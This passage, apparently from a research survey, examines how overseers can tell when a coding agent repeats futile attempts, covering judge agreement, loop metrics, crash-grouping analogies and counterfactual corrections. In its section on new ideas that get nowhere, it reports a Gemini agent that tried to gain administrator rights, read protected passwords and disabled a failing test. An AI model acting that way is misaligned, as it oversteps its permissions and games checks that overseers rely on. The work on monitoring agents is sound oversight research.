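Here *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which two judges agree, and *p*ₑ is the share expected if both judges kept their totals of yeses and noes but assigned them to cases at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. The annotators' kappa was 0.58 for pairs of programs that were 100 to 500 edits apart and 0.25 for pairs further apart. They agreed less on the pairs whose code differed more, where an overseer most needs help.

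Models don't always agree with each other either. In the *SWE-Trail* analysis, two models judged whether a successful and a failed attempt had reached a point where both of their next actions were reasonable. The models gave the same answer for 26 of 43 pairs, or 60.5%. One said yes 31 times and the other 26 times, so they would be expected to agree on 54.6% by chance. Kappa is therefore (0.605 − 0.546) ÷ (1 − 0.546) = 0.13, which means the models agreed barely more often than expected by chance.

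Models agreed with each other more about algorithms. Jangra and Muresan asked six models to rate 100 pairs of programs as identical, variations, distinct or very distinct, then compared each model's ratings with the majority view of the other five. The typical score was about 0.85 on the scale used for TraceSim, where guessing gives 0.5. The general code embedding scored 0.71 against the majority view of all six models, and a comparison of program dependency graphs, which record how each statement depends on others, scored 0.66.

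The models mostly disagreed about how different two programs must be to count as distinct. An overseer could set that cut-off by testing a judge on pairs of programs with known answers. However, this test used only correct solutions to contest problems. Six models can also agree because they share a mistake.

Comparisons of models with people have mostly concerned other questions, and the results vary with the question:

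- *An LLM-as-Judge Metric for Bridging the Gap with Human Evaluation* (2025) reports that, for generated code and program repairs, a model-based judge agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. It fell well short of that on summaries of code.
- In *Idea First, Code Later* (2026), a model and an expert assessed written plans for solving programming problems. They agreed strongly on whether a plan was correct but only moderately on why a wrong plan was wrong, even though the model had a correct plan to refer to.
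- In the joint testing exercise, two models judged whether agents had behaved safely on tasks in Farsi. They disagreed with the human annotators in 22% and 27% of cases, although the annotators could consult the models' verdicts.

The second result is the most relevant to repeated approaches, because an overseer already knows that both attempts failed and wants to know whether they failed for the same reason. The model and the expert agreed less on this kind of question.

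*LMR-BENCH* (2025) identifies a likely source of such disagreements. It tested whether agents could write code that reproduces published research on language models, and both a model and people assessed the results. The model and the people agreed in more than 70% of cases. When they disagreed, the model tended to give weight to surface similarity to a reference solution, while the people looked at the overall reasoning. A judge with that tendency could treat the clinic's attempts 1 and 3 as the same approach because their thoughts share most of their words, and stop the agent just as it had found the right idea.

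## Repetition with progress and repetition without it

An overseer deciding when to step in needs to judge both whether an attempt repeats an earlier one and whether it is futile. An attempt is futile if it can neither succeed nor reveal anything that would help a later attempt succeed. Recognizing repetition, even perfectly, is not enough, because an agent may have good reason to repeat an attempt exactly, and a completely new attempt may have no chance of succeeding.

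| | Worth making | Futile |
|---|---|---|
| Same as before | Checking on a running job; retrying after a temporary network error; rerunning a test after a patch; rerunning a flaky test once or twice | Rerunning a failed test when nothing has changed |
| New | Most ordinary work | Trying one workaround after another to edit a file that the agent has no permission to change |

### Good reasons to repeat a step

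An agent that starts a long job may have to poll it, or check repeatedly whether the job has finished. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) reproduces a coding agent's instructions on when to poll. Polling is right for an outside job that the harness cannot report on, such as a test run on another service. It is wasteful for background work that the harness tracks, because the harness restarts the agent when that work ends. The two kinds of check can look identical in the log, and OpenClaw's exemption for polling tools does not distinguish between them.

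An agent should also repeat an action exactly when the fault is temporary. *Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces ImpasseBench, a benchmark that adds faults to software tasks that agents could otherwise solve. In one version, the agent's workspace fails twice and then recovers. Some agents had a tool for handing the task to a person, and in ten runs they used it before the workspace recovered. All ten runs failed because the agents handed over empty patches. An overseer who stopped every agent at its first repeated error would cause the same kind of failure.

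Retrying is riskier when the first try may have worked. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Sonnet 5 had to send $200 to each of eight coworkers. The first payment went through, but the payment service returned an error. In one run the agent looked up its past payments, found the $200 and moved on to the next person. In another it sent the money again, so the account ran out before the last payment, which the agent charged to the user's card. Because the error would have been the same if the payment had failed, the agent could only tell whether to pay again by checking the account first.

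A flaky test sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code. *AgentAssay* (2026) cites research that found flaky failures make up 2–16% of all test failures in large software projects. Agents may make the problem worse. *Beyond Test Presence* (2026) reports that an automatic check marked tests as potentially flaky at an average rate of 0.435 for agents and 0.301 for people, though not every marked test is flaky.

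Rerunning a failed test once is therefore reasonable, but each further rerun is less useful. Suppose that 16% of failures are flaky and that a flaky test fails half the time. The first rerun has an 8% chance of passing. If that rerun fails, the test is less likely to be flaky, and the chance falls to about 4% for the second rerun, 2% for the third and 1% for the fourth. The command is the same every time, so a fixed rule about identical commands must also count the reruns to distinguish the first from the fourth.

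### New ideas that get nowhere

Most of the faults in ImpasseBench do not go away. In one run, a Gemini 3.5 Flash agent had to fix a bug in a folder it had no permission to change. By step 5, the system had blocked its edit, shown that another user owned the folder, and blocked its attempt to change the permissions. Only a person could restore access. The agent tried the edit again, tried to gain administrator rights and read protected passwords, edited a throwaway copy, disabled the failing test, and continued until it ran out of steps.

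Agents often kept working after the evidence showed they needed outside help. Chen, Zhao and colleagues defined in advance which observations would establish this need. Across eight models without the handover tool, this evidence appeared in 98.6% of runs with a lasting barrier, at about step 7.5 on average. The agents then made another 38.9 calls on average, and 34% of the runs continued to the 80-step limit.

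A detector that compares commands, wording or files would treat many of these steps as new ideas. The "already refuted" test groups them better because every permitted fix needed write access, which the evidence from the first five steps had ruled out. Each further try therefore repeated the same failure.

That test can't identify every futile attempt in advance. An agent might try ten different diagnoses of a bug, each consistent with everything known at the time, and be wrong about all of them. Nothing in the record would have shown that the tenth would fail, although an overseer might still stop the run because of its cost.

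### Three definitions of progress

Because futility is hard to observe, overseers often look for progress instead. Three simple definitions are easy to measure, but each has counterexamples.

A change in the task's state is an imperfect sign of progress. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends treating a run as stuck if the last few rounds produced no measurable change in state. This test can miss an agent that keeps adding and deleting the same line, since every step changes the state. It can also flag an agent that is learning something without changing the state. In *Probing an Embodied LLM*, Zenkri and Brock (2026) gave models a mechanical puzzle with four joints, each of which moves only when the others are in the right positions. Pushing a locked joint doesn't change the puzzle, but it shows that the joint is locked in that arrangement. Pushing it again in the same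 arrangement shows nothing more.

The *Guide* also treats shrinking edits as a sign of stagnation, but edits may shrink either because an agent is tinkering without progress or because it is nearing the right fix.

**New information arrived.** This definition handles the locked joint correctly but fails on the read-only folder, where each workaround could produce a new error message, but none of those messages made the edit possible.

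Chen, Singh and colleagues provide some evidence that agents can learn to avoid repeats that return nothing new. They trained Qwen3-8B on pairs of its own actions, with an exact repeat as the bad example and the action that later broke the loop as the good one. The share of its remaining repeated calls that returned something new rose from 29.9% to 69.8%, though the new results were not necessarily useful.

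**Fewer tests fail.** An agent can meet this definition by disabling a test, as the Gemini agent did. The definition also excludes some real progress. The clinic's only test still failed after attempt 3, the first attempt to use the right idea.

A better definition of progress is a change in the task's state or in the available evidence that makes success more likely. Requiring that success become more likely excludes all these false signs of progress, but someone has to judge whether it has. *Agent-Editing World Model* (2026) makes this judgement more concrete with labelling instructions under which a retry is unhelpful if it comes without a substantive change in "hypothesis, arguments, environment, or method". An overseer can check for each of those changes separately, though what counts as substantive is still a matter of opinion.

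### Repeated work in 1,200 coding runs

In *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) at Purdue University measured how much agents spend on repeated work. They ran four agents on the same 300 software tasks, producing 1,200 trajectories. One agent was Anthropic's Claude Code with the model Sonnet 4.6. The other three used Mini-SWE-Agent, a simple open-source harness, with Sonnet 4.6, MiniMax-M3 and Qwen-3.5 Plus.

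The researchers looked for three behaviours:

- **Subsumed retrieval** means reading code that the run has already retrieved. The detector flags a read of at least five non-empty lines if a single earlier read returned all of that content.
- **Similar script generation** means writing a near-copy of an earlier script. The detector removes blank lines and comments, keeps scripts of at least five lines, and flags a script if its lines have a Jaccard similarity of at least 0.60 with those of an earlier one.
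- **Test re-execution** means running the same tests again without a new patch. The detector groups the runs of each test between one patch and the next, and flags all but the last run in each group.

The table shows how many tasks each behaviour affected, as a range across the four agents, and its average share of a task's cost.

| Behaviour | Tasks affected | Claude Code | Mini-SWE-Agent, Sonnet | Mini-SWE-Agent, MiniMax | Mini-SWE-Agent, Qwen |
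|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subsumed retrieval | 64–92% | 5.0% | 8.4% | 7.9% | 11.4% |
| Similar scripts | 21–68% | 1.0% | 9.6% | 8.9% | 7.9% |
| Test re-execution | 50–83% | 0.8% | 3.2% | 5.4% | 3.4% |
| Any of the three | 79–98% | 6.9% | 21.2% | 22.1% | 22.8% |

Claude Code and the first Mini-SWE-Agent used the same main model, so the harness probably accounts for much of the difference between them. For example, Claude Code's built-in instructions discourage creating new files, and its editing tool shows the agent the updated code. Mini-SWE-Agent edits files through shell commands that may fail without an error message.

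#### Why the count restarts at every patch

Hu and colleagues count a test run as a rerun only if no patch came between it and the previous run, because the same test checks different code after a patch. This avoids the mistake the exact-repeat rule makes when it matches the test runs in the clinic's attempts 1 and 3.

Their rule counts some sensible reruns as inefficient, such as rerunning a flaky test or rerunning a test after someone has repaired the machine. It also resets after every patch, even one that repeats a refuted idea. In the clinic's run, the agent tested each edit once, so the rule would flag nothing.

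Claude Code's run on the task Django-13158 shows the kind of repetition the rule is meant to catch. The agent had to correct the result of one kind of database query in Django, a framework for building websites. It ran `test_qs_combinators` eight times without changing its patch, and each time the test command failed because it could not find a module. The agent then looked at how Django organises its tests, found the project's own test program and passed all 31 tests. The eight failed runs made up 3.19% of the task's cost. They were not evidence against the patch, because the mistake was in how the agent ran the test.

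#### Why agents rerun tests

Hu and colleagues identify three causes, and the Django run is an example of the first, not knowing how a project runs its tests.

The second is trying to recover a lost test signal. On the task sympy-13878, the MiniMax agent ran one test eight times within nine steps, filtering the output differently each time to find the cause of two errors, but the filters kept hiding it. The agent then set its patch aside, ran the test again and found that the environment had caused the errors. Hu and colleagues consider such reruns reasonable at the time, because the agent needed the missing information to decide what to do next. Saving the full output once would have taken less work.

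The third cause is a stalled decision. On django-11141, the agent using Sonnet in Mini-SWE-Agent had a patch that failed only one test, which checked for the old behaviour the task was meant to remove. The agent should have updated the test, but it could not decide whether its instructions allowed this. It ran one group of tests 22 times and another test 18 times without a new patch, until it ran out of steps. The repetition was clearly futile, since rerunning the tests could not clarify the instructions. This is also another counterexample to judging progress by failing tests, because the correct patch was bound to fail the outdated one.

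Between 48% and 73% of the flagged reruns, depending on the agent, came immediately after the previous run. That pattern fits an agent trying another test command or output filter. For the MiniMax agent, 19% of the flagged reruns came at least ten steps later, which fits a stall better.

#### How much of the repetition was useless

The three behaviours can waste money without being futile. In the Django-13158 run, Claude Code wrote four test scripts of 23 to 29 lines that shared 21 lines. One script dealt with a missing database table, and another replaced a function that Django had rejected. The agent was making progress, but it rewrote the whole script for each small correction. The scripts made up 7.1% of the cost of the task, which the agent went on to solve.

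Some repeated reads were useful too. About half of Claude Code's subsumed retrievals happened because a helper agent had read the code and returned only a summary, so the text was in the run's records but the main agent had never seen it. In another example from Django-13158, the Qwen agent tried to edit a function, and the edit failed without an error message. The agent discovered the failure when it read the function again and found the text unchanged. An identical observation can therefore be new evidence if the agent had reason to expect a different one.

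Still, much of the repeated work seems to have been unnecessary. Hu and colleagues wrote seven general instructions, such as reusing scripts and rerunning tests only after a code change or new evidence, and tried them on 200 further tasks from the same benchmark. The cost of Mini-SWE-Agent with Sonnet fell by 41.7%, while the share of tasks it solved hardly changed, from 72.5% to 73.0%. The instructions also told the agent to break out of unproductive loops in general, so the saving did not come only from reducing the three behaviours. The instructions did not always work as intended. On a different set of 100 tasks, Claude Code's test reruns rose by 46%.

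### Cycles and loops

*TIDE* (2026) measures repetition using both the agent's actions and the state of the environment. It treats a trajectory as a path through a graph, where each point is a state, such as the position of the pieces in a puzzle, and each arrow is an action. A cycle is a stretch of the path that starts and ends at the same state without passing through any other state twice. An action that changes nothing is a cycle of one step.

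Returning to an earlier state isn't necessarily a mistake, because the agent may set off in a new direction from there. *TIDE* therefore counts a cycle as a loop only if it immediately follows an identical cycle, with the same states and actions. The loop ratio is

LR = number of actions in loops ÷ total number of actions.

Suppose an agent moves around a maze with five squares, A to E, and takes these ten actions:

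| Actions | Path | What it counts as |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | A → B → C → A | A cycle |
| 4–6 | A → B → C → A | A loop of 3 actions |
| 7 | A → D | Neither |
| 8 | D → D, into a wall | A cycle |
| 9 | D → D, into the same wall | A loop of 1 action |
| 10 | D → E | Neither |

The loop ratio is (3 + 1) ÷ 10 = 40%. If the agent had visited D and come back to A between its two rounds, the second round would not have been a loop.

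The pseudocode in *TIDE*, followed literally, gives only 10% for this path because it compares each cycle with the last one it found. During the agent's second round, the program also finds cycles from B to B and from C to C, so when the agent returns to A, the program no longer has the first round to compare. If the published figures were computed this way, they count only repeated actions that changed nothing.

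The researchers tested 17 models in five environments, with these results:

| Environment | Task | Median loop ratio | Highest loop ratio | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlocksWorld | Rearrange stacks of blocks | 2.0% | 51.0% | 15.8% | 0.0% |
| FrozenLake | Cross a grid without falling into a hole | 5.3% | 63.3% | 32.0% | 0.2% |
| Sudoku | Fill in a number grid | 4.2% | 34.3% | 22.5% | 0.1% |
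| AlfWorld | Do household tasks described in text | 0.5% | 10.4% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| WebShop | Find and buy a product | 2.1% | 36.7% | 36.7% | 0.0% |

The share of an agent's actions that are part of loops depends heavily on the environment. For Qwen3-4B-Instruct, it was over a third in WebShop and almost zero in AlfWorld. The strongest models tested rarely looped in any environment, and newer models may loop even less.

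*TIDE* concludes that a low loop ratio is necessary but not sufficient for good performance. It is clearly not sufficient, since GLM-4-32B had a ratio of 0.0% in AlfWorld and completed only 37.9% of the tasks, so it must often have failed without looping. The results give less support to the claim that a low ratio is necessary. In FrozenLake, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct had a ratio of 37.7% and solved 61% of the tasks, while Llama-3.1-8B had a ratio of 5.4% and solved 12%.

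A measure that ignores the state can count sensible actions as repetition. Zenkri and Brock define an action loop as any sequence of three or more actions that occurs twice in a trial. In their puzzle, a joint that was locked the first time may move the second time because another joint has moved in between. Even so, success rates were lower where more trials contained action loops, with a correlation of −0.69. *OdysseyArena* (2026) avoids this problem by counting a repeated action only if the agent takes it again immediately, from the same state and without progress.

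State is harder to define for a coding agent than for a maze. It could mean only the project's files, or also installed software, running programs and anything else that affects the result. Either definition leaves out what the agent knows. When the clinic's agent restores the code after attempt 1, the files return to their original state and the path forms a cycle, but the agent now has evidence that a fixed hour fails in July.

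### Attempt 4 again

Attempt 4 in the clinic case repeats attempt 3's edit and test command exactly. This is the right thing to do because a colleague has since restored the time-zone data. The exact-repeat rule flags the edit. Hu and colleagues' rule does not flag the test run, because the agent has just edited the code. The labelling instructions in *Agent-Editing World Model* would also allow the repeat, because the environment has changed.

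*TIDE*'s measure would not count attempt 4 as a loop either, but the reason depends on what the state includes. If the state includes only the code, attempt 4 starts from the same state as attempt 3 and is not counted only because it works, so the agent never restores the original code. That does not help an overseer who has to decide before the test runs. If the state also includes the time-zone data, attempt 4 starts from a state in which the agent has not acted before, and the overseer can see the difference in advance.

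As with the payment, a quick check of the machine would show whether repeating the attempt makes sense.

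## Which crash and bug-report methods carry over to agent runs

Most parts of crash grouping and duplicate detection have an obvious counterpart for agents, but some of the counterparts work badly.

| Older method | Counterpart for agents | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Compare stack frames | Compare steps of the trajectory | Only steps that the failed check depended on |
| Ignore functions that are never at fault | Ignore routine steps, such as listing files | Ignore the command but keep what the agent concluded from it |
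| Give more weight to frames near the crash | Give more weight to steps near the failed check | No |
| Sort reports into buckets | Sort attempts into families | Yes, with a guard against chains |
| Rank the most similar earlier reports | Show the three earlier attempts that a new one most resembles | Yes |

### Frames and steps

Every frame in a crash's stack is a call that hasn't finished, so each one is part of how the program reached the crash. An agent's trajectory records finished steps, many of which have nothing to do with the failure. When the clinic's attempt 2 fails, for example, the trajectory includes making and undoing attempt 1, so comparing the full trajectories that led to the two failures would mostly measure the history they share.

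The graph that Bi and colleagues build in AgentScope is closer to a stack. It links two steps only if one depends on the other for control or data. An overseer could start at the failed check and follow the links backwards. For attempt 2, this would leave the late January time, the diagnosis, the edit to `seasonal_shift` and the test run. A program can reliably record some links, such as which files a test loaded. But a language model usually has to infer the link between what the agent read and what it concluded, and it may guess wrong.

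Microsoft could ignore `memcpy` because long experience had shown that it was never the root cause, but there is no such record for routine agent steps such as reads. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) restarted a coding agent many times from points along each of its failed runs and recorded how often it then solved the task. They call the step with the largest fall in this success rate the decisive step. In 47 failed runs, 81% of the decisive steps were reads, compared with 75% of all steps, so reads were at least as likely as other steps to be decisive.

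In one of these runs, on the plotting library Matplotlib, 9 of 32 continuations from step 5 succeeded, but none of 32 from step 6 did. The damage came from the agent's conclusion at step 6 that the fix belonged in a different class. The command it ran there was a harmless file search. An overseer can therefore ignore the search command but should keep the conclusion. Weighting steps by rarity, as TraceSim does, may be safer than using a fixed list of steps to ignore, because it gives little weight to a command found in every run and more to an unusual conclusion.

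Weighting steps by their distance from the failed check works poorly for a similar reason. The decisive step came 28% of the way through the median run, and in 35 of the 47 runs it came no later than the agent's first edit. These positions are approximate, because most of the runs lost their chance of success gradually, and in Shen and colleagues' simulation their method found the exact decisive step only 28% of the time. Even so, a formula that favoured the last few steps would mostly compare the effects of earlier mistakes.

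An overseer comparing approaches needs the step where the idea is easiest to read, usually the stated diagnosis or the edit, even if the idea began elsewhere. Only 6% of decisive steps were edits, but an edit still records what the agent decided to do. It therefore makes more sense to weight steps by kind, with diagnoses and edits first, than by position.

### Families and ranked candidates

A family of attempts corresponds to a bucket of crash reports and has the same problem: a chain of similar pairs can put dissimilar members in one group. In *ProbeAgent*, Huang, Ma and colleagues (2026) grouped 961 agent failures by cause, first linking pairs that seemed to share an error. They then required the average similarity within each group to exceed, by a set margin, the similarity between any member and any outsider. This produced 505 groups. Without the requirement there were 23, one of which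 held 650 failures.

The smaller groups were also more accurate. When a model assigned new failures to groups, the model's second comparison confirmed 91.8% of the assignments with the requirement and 78.0% without it. But 381 of the 505 groups contained a single failure, so the requirement may have separated many failures that belonged together. This is less of a problem within one run, because an overseer can compare a new attempt with every earlier one.

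Presenting a ranked list of possible matches carries over best, because it leaves the decision to the reader. An overseer might report, "This resembles attempt 1, which failed because the July appointment printed an hour early." The reason lets the reader check whether the match matters. The reader must also be able to answer that none of the candidates match, since a ranking always puts something first, even when nothing matches.

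A single run rarely has enough attempts to need a search, but a store of past runs does. *DeepEdu-F* (2026) describes an educational agent that failed 142 of 500 tasks. Of those failures, 115 resembled at least one later failure when a program compared embeddings of the error descriptions and diagnoses. A search of stored failures would therefore often have found a similar earlier one. However, the comparison measured how similar the text was, and 17 failures each resembled at least 20 later ones, so some matches were probably quite broad.

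### A signature for an attempt

*DeepAnalyze* (2021) gives an example of a Windows bucket label, `MEMORY_CORRUPTION_c0000005_contoso.exe!WriteToChild`. It combines the type of problem, the error code and the function that the system blames. A signature for an agent's attempt can combine evidence in the same way, but it needs different parts:

- the diagnosis
- the kind of change
- the relevant state of the environment
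- the evidence from the failed check, including which input produced it

For the clinic, the signatures would be:

| Part | Attempt 1 | Attempt 2 | Attempt 3 | Attempt 4, before its test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | Times are an hour late all year | Times are an hour late all year | The correction depends on the time zone's rules | The correction depends on the time zone's rules |
| Kind of change | Subtract a fixed hour | Subtract a fixed hour | Apply the zone's rules | Apply the zone's rules |
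| Environment | No time-zone data | No time-zone data | No time-zone data | Time-zone data present |
| Evidence | July prints as 08:00 | July falls outside opening hours | January prints as 08:00 | None yet |

The signature leaves out the function that the agent edited, because moving the same subtraction elsewhere doesn't make it a new idea. An overseer would compare the parts in order:

1. If no earlier attempt has the same diagnosis and kind of change, the attempt is new.
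2. If one does, the overseer checks whether the environment has changed in a way that could alter the earlier result. If it has, the attempt deserves another try.
3. Otherwise, the overseer checks whether the evidence so far already rules the attempt out. If it does, the attempt is a repeat.

Like the "already refuted" test, this method classes attempt 2 as a repeat, attempt 3 as new, and attempt 4 as worth another try. The agreement is weak evidence for the method, since the clinic's attempts influenced which parts it includes.

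The diagnosis and the kind of change are the hardest parts to fill in, because a model has to write them at a suitable level of detail. *EvoGroup* (2026) describes a similar step, in which a model reduces each failure to its location, its cause and what to do about it, and drops details that matter only to that run. An overseer could ask the model for the summary three times and use it only if all three versions agree, much as *FuzzingBrain-Bench V1* requires three matching crash signatures. Agreement would show that the summary is stable, but it could still be wrong.

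The environment is also difficult because an overseer has to record the time-zone data during attempt 3, before anyone knows it matters. Recording every installed file would capture it, but then any harmless update could make a failed approach look worth retrying.

### Agents read their own failures

When two people's programs crash at the same instruction, their reports are usually roughly independent because neither person knows about the other. There are exceptions, and Glerum and colleagues mention a single computer that sent 27,000 error reports during a malware outbreak in 2007. An agent's attempts are normally dependent, because the history given to the model during the second attempt usually contains the first.

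*Feedback That Backfires* (2026) tested small language models and reports that after a failed call entered the history, the same call was the most likely next action in a large fraction of cases. It was never the most likely action before the failure. In the mathematical model in *Why Retrying Fails* (2026), if a failed attempt in the history raises the chance of another error, clearing the history before a retry reduces the number of attempts needed.

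Not every series of failures has this cause. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an agent whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time overall but only 57.2% after a failed edit. Harder tasks may explain part of that gap, since they produce more failed edits.

In *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?*, Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave an agent five retries after each of 181 failed repairs, one without any memory of the failure and four with different records of it. Every retry began with the original code. If all the failures had been equally easy to repair, about 19 of the 181 would have failed all five retries and about one would have passed all five. Instead, 63 failed all five and 17 passed all five. Some bugs were hard enough that the agent kept failing, even without the failed attempt in its history, so two failures in a row are poor evidence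 that the agent tried the same thing twice.

Grouping failures, unlike counting them, doesn't require them to be independent. Microsoft needed to know how many users a bug affected, while an agent's overseer only needs to know whether this attempt repeats an earlier one. Dependence may even help, because if an agent tends to repeat its failures, a suspected repeat is more likely to be real. But the overseer can't treat three failures by one agent as three independent pieces of evidence against an idea.

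### One run instead of millions of reports

Microsoft had enough reports to test an explanation across many of them. Glerum and colleagues describe a programmer investigating a shared lock, which lets only one part of a program use something at a time, who wrote a query to find the lock's holder and ran it on 10,000 memory dumps. An overseer with one agent run may have three or four attempts, which is too few to learn which steps are rare or what similarity threshold to use.

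Past runs can fill some of this gap. An organisation that uses the same agent every day may have thousands of trajectories from which to learn the weights and thresholds. An overseer can also create new evidence by restarting the agent from a saved state, whereas Microsoft could not replay a crash on a customer's computer at will. But Shen and colleagues used an average of 331 continuations for each failed run they studied, which is reasonable for research but too many for supervising a single task.

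### Judging before the answer is known

Crash-reporting systems can wait for more reports and re-sort old ones later, but an overseer has to judge an attempt while the agent is working, usually before anyone knows the correct fix.

Live grouping is possible when the evidence arrives quickly. In *FuzzingBrain-Bench V1*, the system keeps a set of crash signatures for each run and immediately tells the model whether each crash is "new" or "duplicate". An overseer of a coding agent could do something similar after each failed test. Waiting for the result is often sensible, because one more test run usually takes little time or compute and may show whether the agent is repeating itself. Waiting doesn't help if the attempt itself is expensive or can do damage, such as sending a payment twice.

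### Mistakes that correct themselves

Glerum and colleagues could accept sometimes merging two different bugs, because reports of the second keep arriving after a programmer fixes the first. But an agent run produces no further reports once it is stopped. If an overseer had mistaken attempt 3 for a repeat of attempt 1 and ended the run, the record would not have shown that the right idea needed only one more repair to work.

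An organisation can recover some of this feedback by letting a random sample of flagged runs continue. Suppose a detector flags 1,000 runs and the organisation stops 950 of them. If 10 of the other 50 succeed, about 20% of all the flagged runs would probably have succeeded if allowed to continue. Someone can then read the 10 successful runs to see whether the detector merged different ideas or correctly found a repeat that the agent later moved past. This improves the detector for later runs, but it doesn't help the 950 already stopped. False merges are therefore more harmful in agent runs than in crash reporting, and a threshold borrowed from a crash system will probably merge attempts too readily.

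### What could serve as the fix

Klees and colleagues labelled crashes by checking which ones disappeared after the same fix. To do the same with failed agent runs, an overseer has to correct what the agent got wrong, such as a false assumption or a missing fact. Supplying the correct patch would make every attempt succeed, so all the failures would look the same. Agents are also partly random, so one success after a correction may be luck.

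Human labels are not an easy substitute. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 29 failed runs in which annotators had marked the decisive mistake, and judged the label uncertain in 14. Some runs contained several separate attempts, each with its own mistake. Labels from language models have a related problem. Shen and colleagues found that 64 of 95 steps that their four main model judges had marked as a first mistake caused no measured fall in the agent's chance of success.

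Experiments can provide better evidence, either by looking for the same error in new tasks or by supplying a correction to the failed attempts.

### Sibling tasks

ProbeAgent, the system by Huang and colleagues, tests an explanation of a failure by trying to reproduce the error elsewhere. Suppose an agent correctly analyses a spreadsheet file but stops without saving the required report. ProbeAgent proceeds as follows:

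1. A language model explains the failure by naming the wrong or missing action, the point in the task where it happened, the condition that triggered it and a correction. Here, the agent stopped after the calculation when the task required a saved file.
2. The system builds new tasks, called siblings, that keep the trigger but change other details. One sibling might use a database instead of a spreadsheet file and still require a saved result.
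3. It checks each sibling. A reference solution must pass, doing nothing must fail, and a separate model looks for shortcuts and unclear instructions.
4. The same agent attempts the siblings, and a model judges whether it makes the same error for the same reason. A failure with a different cause doesn't count.

If at least three siblings are available, the system labels the error "agent behavior" when it recurs in at least two thirds of them, "task-specific" when it recurs in none, and "weak" otherwise.

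Huang and colleagues collected 239 explanations in this experiment and had the budget to test 119.

| Result | Explanations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Recurred in no sibling | 48 | 40.3% |
| Weak recurrence | 26 | 21.8% |
| Fewer than three siblings tested | 25 | 21.0% |
| Agent behaviour | 20 | 16.8% |

Among the 94 explanations with enough siblings, about half never recurred and about a fifth met the standard for agent behaviour. So a plausible explanation of one failure is often a poor predictor of what the agent will do in another task.

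An explanation can be right even if the error doesn't recur, because the error may have depended on a detail that the siblings changed, or the agent may make it only occasionally. Recurrence shows that the agent tends to make the error, but the tendency can be weak. ProbeAgent counts a sibling if the error occurs in any of its runs, and the search runs the agent three times in each environment. If an agent made an error independently in 30% of runs, it would have a 66% chance of making it at least once in three runs. With three siblings, it would have about a 73% chance of meeting the two-thirds standard.

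The generated environments may also be faulty. Huang and colleagues examined 20 of them by hand and found that six had a wrong expected answer or an unclear output format.

A sibling of the clinic task might be a New York train timetable whose times are wrong only in winter. If the agent again applied one correction to the whole year, this would suggest a habit of assuming constant offsets. It would not show that attempts 1 and 2 shared that assumption, because the sibling task provides no direct evidence about either attempt. A judge would still have to match both attempts to the same explanation.

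ProbeAgent's grouping provides some evidence of how well such matching works. The system produced 536 descriptions of shared or individual errors from 1,244 failures across 22 combinations of models and harnesses. Two people judged 30 of the failures, each paired once with its own group's description and once with a similar description from another group. On average, they accepted 90.0% of the assigned descriptions and rejected 83.3% of the alternatives. The test was small, but it shows that people can often tell similar errors apart when given clear descriptions.

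### Supplying the missing fact

The more direct test is to give both failed attempts the same correction and see whether both would then succeed. In outline:

1. Restore the files, the environment and the history to the start of each attempt.
2. Add a correction to the history, such as "July appointments already print correctly".
3. Let the agent continue many times from each starting point.
4. Repeat the continuations with a placebo, an irrelevant message of the same length from the same source.
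5. Compare the success rates.

The effect of a correction *c* on attempt *i* is

Eᵢ(c) = P(success with c) − P(success with the placebo).

If *E*₁(*c*) and *E*₂(*c*) are both clearly above zero, the correction helps both attempts, which is evidence that they share a remedy. In the clinic example, the fact about July should help attempts 1 and 2, since it gives the agent a reason to subtract the hour only in winter. It shouldn't help attempt 3 if the agent keeps that attempt's approach, because the patch already allows for the seasons. Restoring the time-zone data should help attempt 3 but not attempts 1 and 2.

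The correction has to be minimal, as in the remedy criterion. The correction "July is already correct" tests one assumption, whereas a full description of the working patch would make all three attempts succeed whether or not they had failed for the same reason.

DoVer, a method by Ma and colleagues, already tests corrections on single failures. It divides a run wherever the agent makes a new plan, proposes an explanation of what went wrong in each part, edits the plan or an instruction to correct it, and reruns the agent three times. An explanation is validated if at least two reruns succeed. It is refuted if fewer than two succeed and, in at least two, the agent follows the edit but makes little progress. On three sets of web and research tasks, DoVer validated 15–35% of explanations and refuted 14–24%. The other 29–67% were inconclusive, usually because the agent had not carried out the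 correction. In one case, DoVer told a browsing agent to jump to the bottom of an article, but the agent had no tool for that.

Results from three reruns depend heavily on chance. In Ye and colleagues' study, a plain retry repaired 29.8% of failures. If an unaided rerun succeeds 30% of the time, at least two of three reruns will succeed about 22% of the time without any correction. The chance may have been lower on Ma and colleagues' tasks, but the example shows why the placebo matters.

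The placebo must come from the same source as the correction because models respond differently to the same statement depending on who seems to have made it. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) cites a study in which models explicitly corrected wrong claims 23 to 93 percentage points more often when the claims appeared in messages from users, tools or memory than when they appeared in the model's own thoughts. A correction presented as a user's message might therefore work partly because the agent pays more attention to users. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) mentions a related control for edited actions, replaying the original action as a placebo.

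Restoring the starting point is also difficult. Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored five copies of a program from each of 24 saved states. In a test with simulated tool failures, the copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run for 9 states at a low failure rate and 20 at a higher one. The saved states had left out the program's position in its sequence of random numbers, and including it removed the differences. Researchers should therefore compare restored copies with the original run as well as with one another. Shen and colleagues could reproduce 70 of 94 trajectories (74%) from real coding runs and had to drop the rest.

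Even if the correction rescues both attempts, they may not have failed for the same reason. Ma and colleagues found that several corrections could each repair the same failure. The agent also continues from the start of the attempt, so it may switch to an unrelated approach that happens to work. Inserting the correction later would keep the continuation closer to the original attempt, but by then the agent may already be committed to the mistake.

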